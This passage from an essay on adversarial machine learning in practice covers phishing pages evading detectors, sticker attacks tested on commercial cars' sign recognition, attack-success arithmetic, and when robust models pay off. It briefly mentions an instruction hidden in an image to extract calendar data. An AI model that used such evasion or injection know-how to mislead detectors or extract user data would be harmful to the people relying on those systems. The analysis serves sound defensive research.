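Participants noticed small spelling mistakes more readily than a completely new background. A page with typing errors deceived 15% of them and one with a new background 50%, so the page with typing errors would have to get past the detector more than three times as often to catch as many victims. A limit on the number of changed pixels would still favour the typing errors, because they change fewer pixels.

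The real evasive pages deceived fewer people than ordinary phishing did, but the evasion may not be the cause, because the ordinary pages came from an older dataset and covered more brands. Yuan and colleagues also told participants in advance that the study was about phishing. Draganovic and colleagues did not tell their 126 participants, and some well-made pages deceived most of them, including IT experts.

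### Models that change during the attack

A deployed model may change while an attacker is preparing an attack. The company in Draganovic's study trains better detectors on the difficult pages in its queue, so a trick that works today becomes training data for the next version. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that models that change in this way are especially hard to evade, and that earlier reviews of intrusion detection left this out.

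Retraining doesn't necessarily remove a weakness. Models trained on similar data often make similar mistakes, which is why attacks transfer between them. A phishing page also only needs to work until it appears on a blocklist, so retraining the detector on it a week later may be too late. When the company itself is the attacker, it can exploit model updates by passing an audit and then changing the model's decisions.

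### Altered traffic signs and real cars

The largest measured gap between research models and commercial products is in traffic sign recognition. Many cars read signs with a camera and show them to the driver. Researchers have designed stickers that stop a model from detecting a sign, and *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial system. But such tests covered only one car at a time.

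*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. The researchers rebuilt three published attacks (RP2, SIB and FTE) and prepared each one on two openly available detectors, because the cars' software is secret. Two of the cars recognized stop signs and three recognized speed limits, which gave 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign. The researchers drove past each altered sign three times at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a car park.

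| Attack | Success on unfamiliar models, original paper | Stop-sign combinations that worked | Speed-limit combinations that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 4 | 0 of 6 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 4 | 0 of 6 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 4 | 0 of 6 |

The attacks' average success rate on the cars was 6.67%, compared with 51.6% in the original papers. Results on research models did not predict which attacks would work, since the attack with the best results on those models failed on every car.

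The 6.67% success rate is an average across 30 combinations, not the chance that a given attempt succeeds. Two combinations, both targeting stop-sign detection in the same car, worked in all three runs, and the other 28 never worked. An attacker could rent that car, as the researchers could, and find out which sticker works before putting it on a real sign. The sticker would then threaten every car of that model on the road, but none of the other three models.

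Wang and colleagues think the cars' memory may be a major reason for the difference. They showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four car models still had the sign in memory. An ordinary tracker drops a lost object after about three seconds, but these cars store the sign until they have passed it.

If a car remembers the signs it has detected, a hiding attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign. An attack that works 90% of the time at each of ten independent moments hides the sign throughout only 35% of the time. An attack that makes the car detect a false sign needs to succeed only once, so even a 10% chance at each of the ten moments gives it a 65% chance overall ($1 - 0.9^{10}$). Using a measure that includes memory, Wang and colleagues found that some hiding attacks with published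 success rates of about 50% to 90% succeed at most 6.6% of the time, even with white-box access.

Memory can't explain all of the results, though. The car without it resisted all six stop-sign attacks, while the car that was fooled twice has it. Differences between the cars' own detection models and the two research detectors may matter as much. Some attacks may also have failed by chance, since each combination was run three times and an attack that works half the time would fail all three runs in one case out of eight. Chance is very unlikely to explain all 28 failures, but it might explain a few.

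### From a fooled model to a successful attack

Memory is one of several steps between a model's mistake and the result an attacker wants. Suppose that an attack fools a model in 90% of cases when the attacker tests it on the model alone. In 60% of those cases it survives the preprocessing, and half of the remaining attacks pass a later check, such as a clerk's review:

$$0.9 \times 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.27$$

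A 27% success rate is poor for a forger with one chance to open an account, especially if failure leads to a police report, but a spammer who sends a thousand cheap messages would get about 270 through. Even if the later check stopped 95% of the messages that reached it instead of half, 27 would get through.

Repeated attempts help an attacker most when they are independent. If each attempt has a 27% chance of success, five independent attempts have a 79% chance of succeeding at least once ($1 - 0.73^5 = 0.79$). But five uploads of the same forged card may all fail at the same check, and a filter that recognizes the first of 1,000 spam messages can block the rest.

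An attacker can also improve the weakest step, for example by accounting for the preprocessing. Sitawarin and colleagues reported that preprocessing can make attacks up to seven times less effective, and attackers who account for it can often avoid much of that loss. If every attack in the example survived preprocessing, the overall success rate would rise from 27% to 45%.

An attack usually continues after the last technical check, because few attackers want a wrong label for its own sake. A phisher wants a password, and the instruction that Trail of Bits hid in a picture was meant to extract calendar data. Yuan's participants failed to recognize 37% of real, evasive phishing pages. If 27% of phishing pages reached a user and deceived users at that rate, only 10% would succeed. Phishers lose very little when an attempt fails, and Apruzzese (2022) pointed out in a conference talk that they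 carry on despite knowing that most attempts do.

### When a robust model is worth its cost

Since attackers look for the cheapest method, a company has to ask whether they would attack its model. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that for most companies a model hardened against adversarial examples costs more than it saves. Training one can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, and the resulting model is usually less accurate on ordinary inputs.

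Let $A$ be the ordinary model's accuracy, $z$ the accuracy lost by hardening it, and $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs $c_n$, and a successful attack costs $c_a$. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the robust model makes no more errors on attacks than on other inputs. Leaving training costs aside, the two models are equally good when

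$$c_n(1-p)(1-A) + c_a\,p = c_n(1-p)(1-A+z) + c_a\,p\,(1-A+z)$$

If both kinds of error are equally harmful, this simplifies to $z = Ap$. With 95% accuracy and a 1% attack rate, the robust model can lose at most 0.95 percentage points, so it must be at least 94.05% accurate.

The extra cost of training lowers this limit further. Suppose each error costs €1 and the robust model loses half a point of accuracy. It then saves €0.0045 per prediction, so it takes 10 million predictions to recover an extra training cost of €45,000. The acceptable loss of accuracy also falls, to about a quarter of a point, if later steps in the chain above stop most attacks so that only 27% succeed.

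But the result depends heavily on what an attack costs. Solving the equation for $z$ gives

$$z = \frac{c_a\,p\,A}{c_n(1-p) + c_a\,p}$$

If a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, the robust model can lose 8.7 points and still break even. At a hundred times the cost, it can lose almost 48. Raff and colleagues recognize that a successful attack can cost much more than an ordinary error. A lender that wrongly approves an honest customer may recover the money through the courts, but a fraudster may already have moved it abroad. They therefore recommend robust models where an attack is realistic and a successful one would be expensive.

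Companies sometimes prefer cheaper measures outside the model, such as cryptographic signatures that reveal whether someone has altered their training data. Apruzzese and colleagues also see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, since such attackers are more common. This is compatible with Athalye's demand that researchers test every defence against an attacker who knows it completely, as long as companies don't treat success against attackers with limited knowledge as proof that a defence would stop an informed one.

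### What the lack of reported attacks shows

The calculation needs a value for $p$, and nobody knows how often people attack deployed models with these methods. If such attacks are rare, the case against expensive defences is strong. Apruzzese and colleagues found no evidence of gradient-based attacks in the incident database or the phishing data, and report that practitioners give such attacks low priority. They add that attackers may compute gradients after all, but "we cannot prove it (yet)".

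A successful attack may leave little evidence. If a forged card fools the bank's network, the log shows an ordinary "genuine" result, and the bank may blame a later loss on common fraud. A company that discovers an attack also has reasons to keep quiet. An earlier survey by Grosse and colleagues collected cases of poisoning and evasion from practitioners, so the incident database doesn't include everything that companies experience.

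The absence of public reports is better evidence against widespread attacks than against a few careful attacks on valuable targets. Suppose that victims notice and publicly report one attack in 200. If there had been 100 attacks, the chance of seeing no reports would be $0.995^{100}$, or 61%, so the absence of reports would be weak evidence against attacks on that scale. With 2,000 attacks, the chance would be less than one in 10,000.

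Practitioners' lack of concern is even weaker evidence. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals and found that those with a background in security were more concerned about attacks on machine learning. A background in machine learning made no significant difference, though a survey of 12 people could easily miss a real one. If the people who build models think less about attacks, they may also be less likely to recognize one. The academic half of the study had students poison training data and measured how well the exercises work as teaching, not how often attacks happen.

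The dispute is partly about what counts as an attack. If an adversarial example is any input that someone deliberately changes to mislead a model, a phishing page with a blurred logo qualifies, and criminals produce such inputs all the time. Evidence is missing for attacks computed from a model's gradients. Even a captured example might not show whether the attacker used gradients, because a file altered by random search can look much like one altered with them.

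Criminals have also attacked processing steps, for example by using zero-width characters in phishing emails in 2018, but researchers carried out the Gmail and Trail of Bits attacks. There is no comparable field evidence of malicious attacks on explanations, since the studies of phishing pages and cars covered only what the systems detected. Such attacks would also be harder to notice than a missed phishing page, which may at least lead to a stolen password and a complaint. A rejected loan applicant who receives a misleading reason has nothing to compare it with, and the bank that supplied it is unlikely to disclose that it was misleading.
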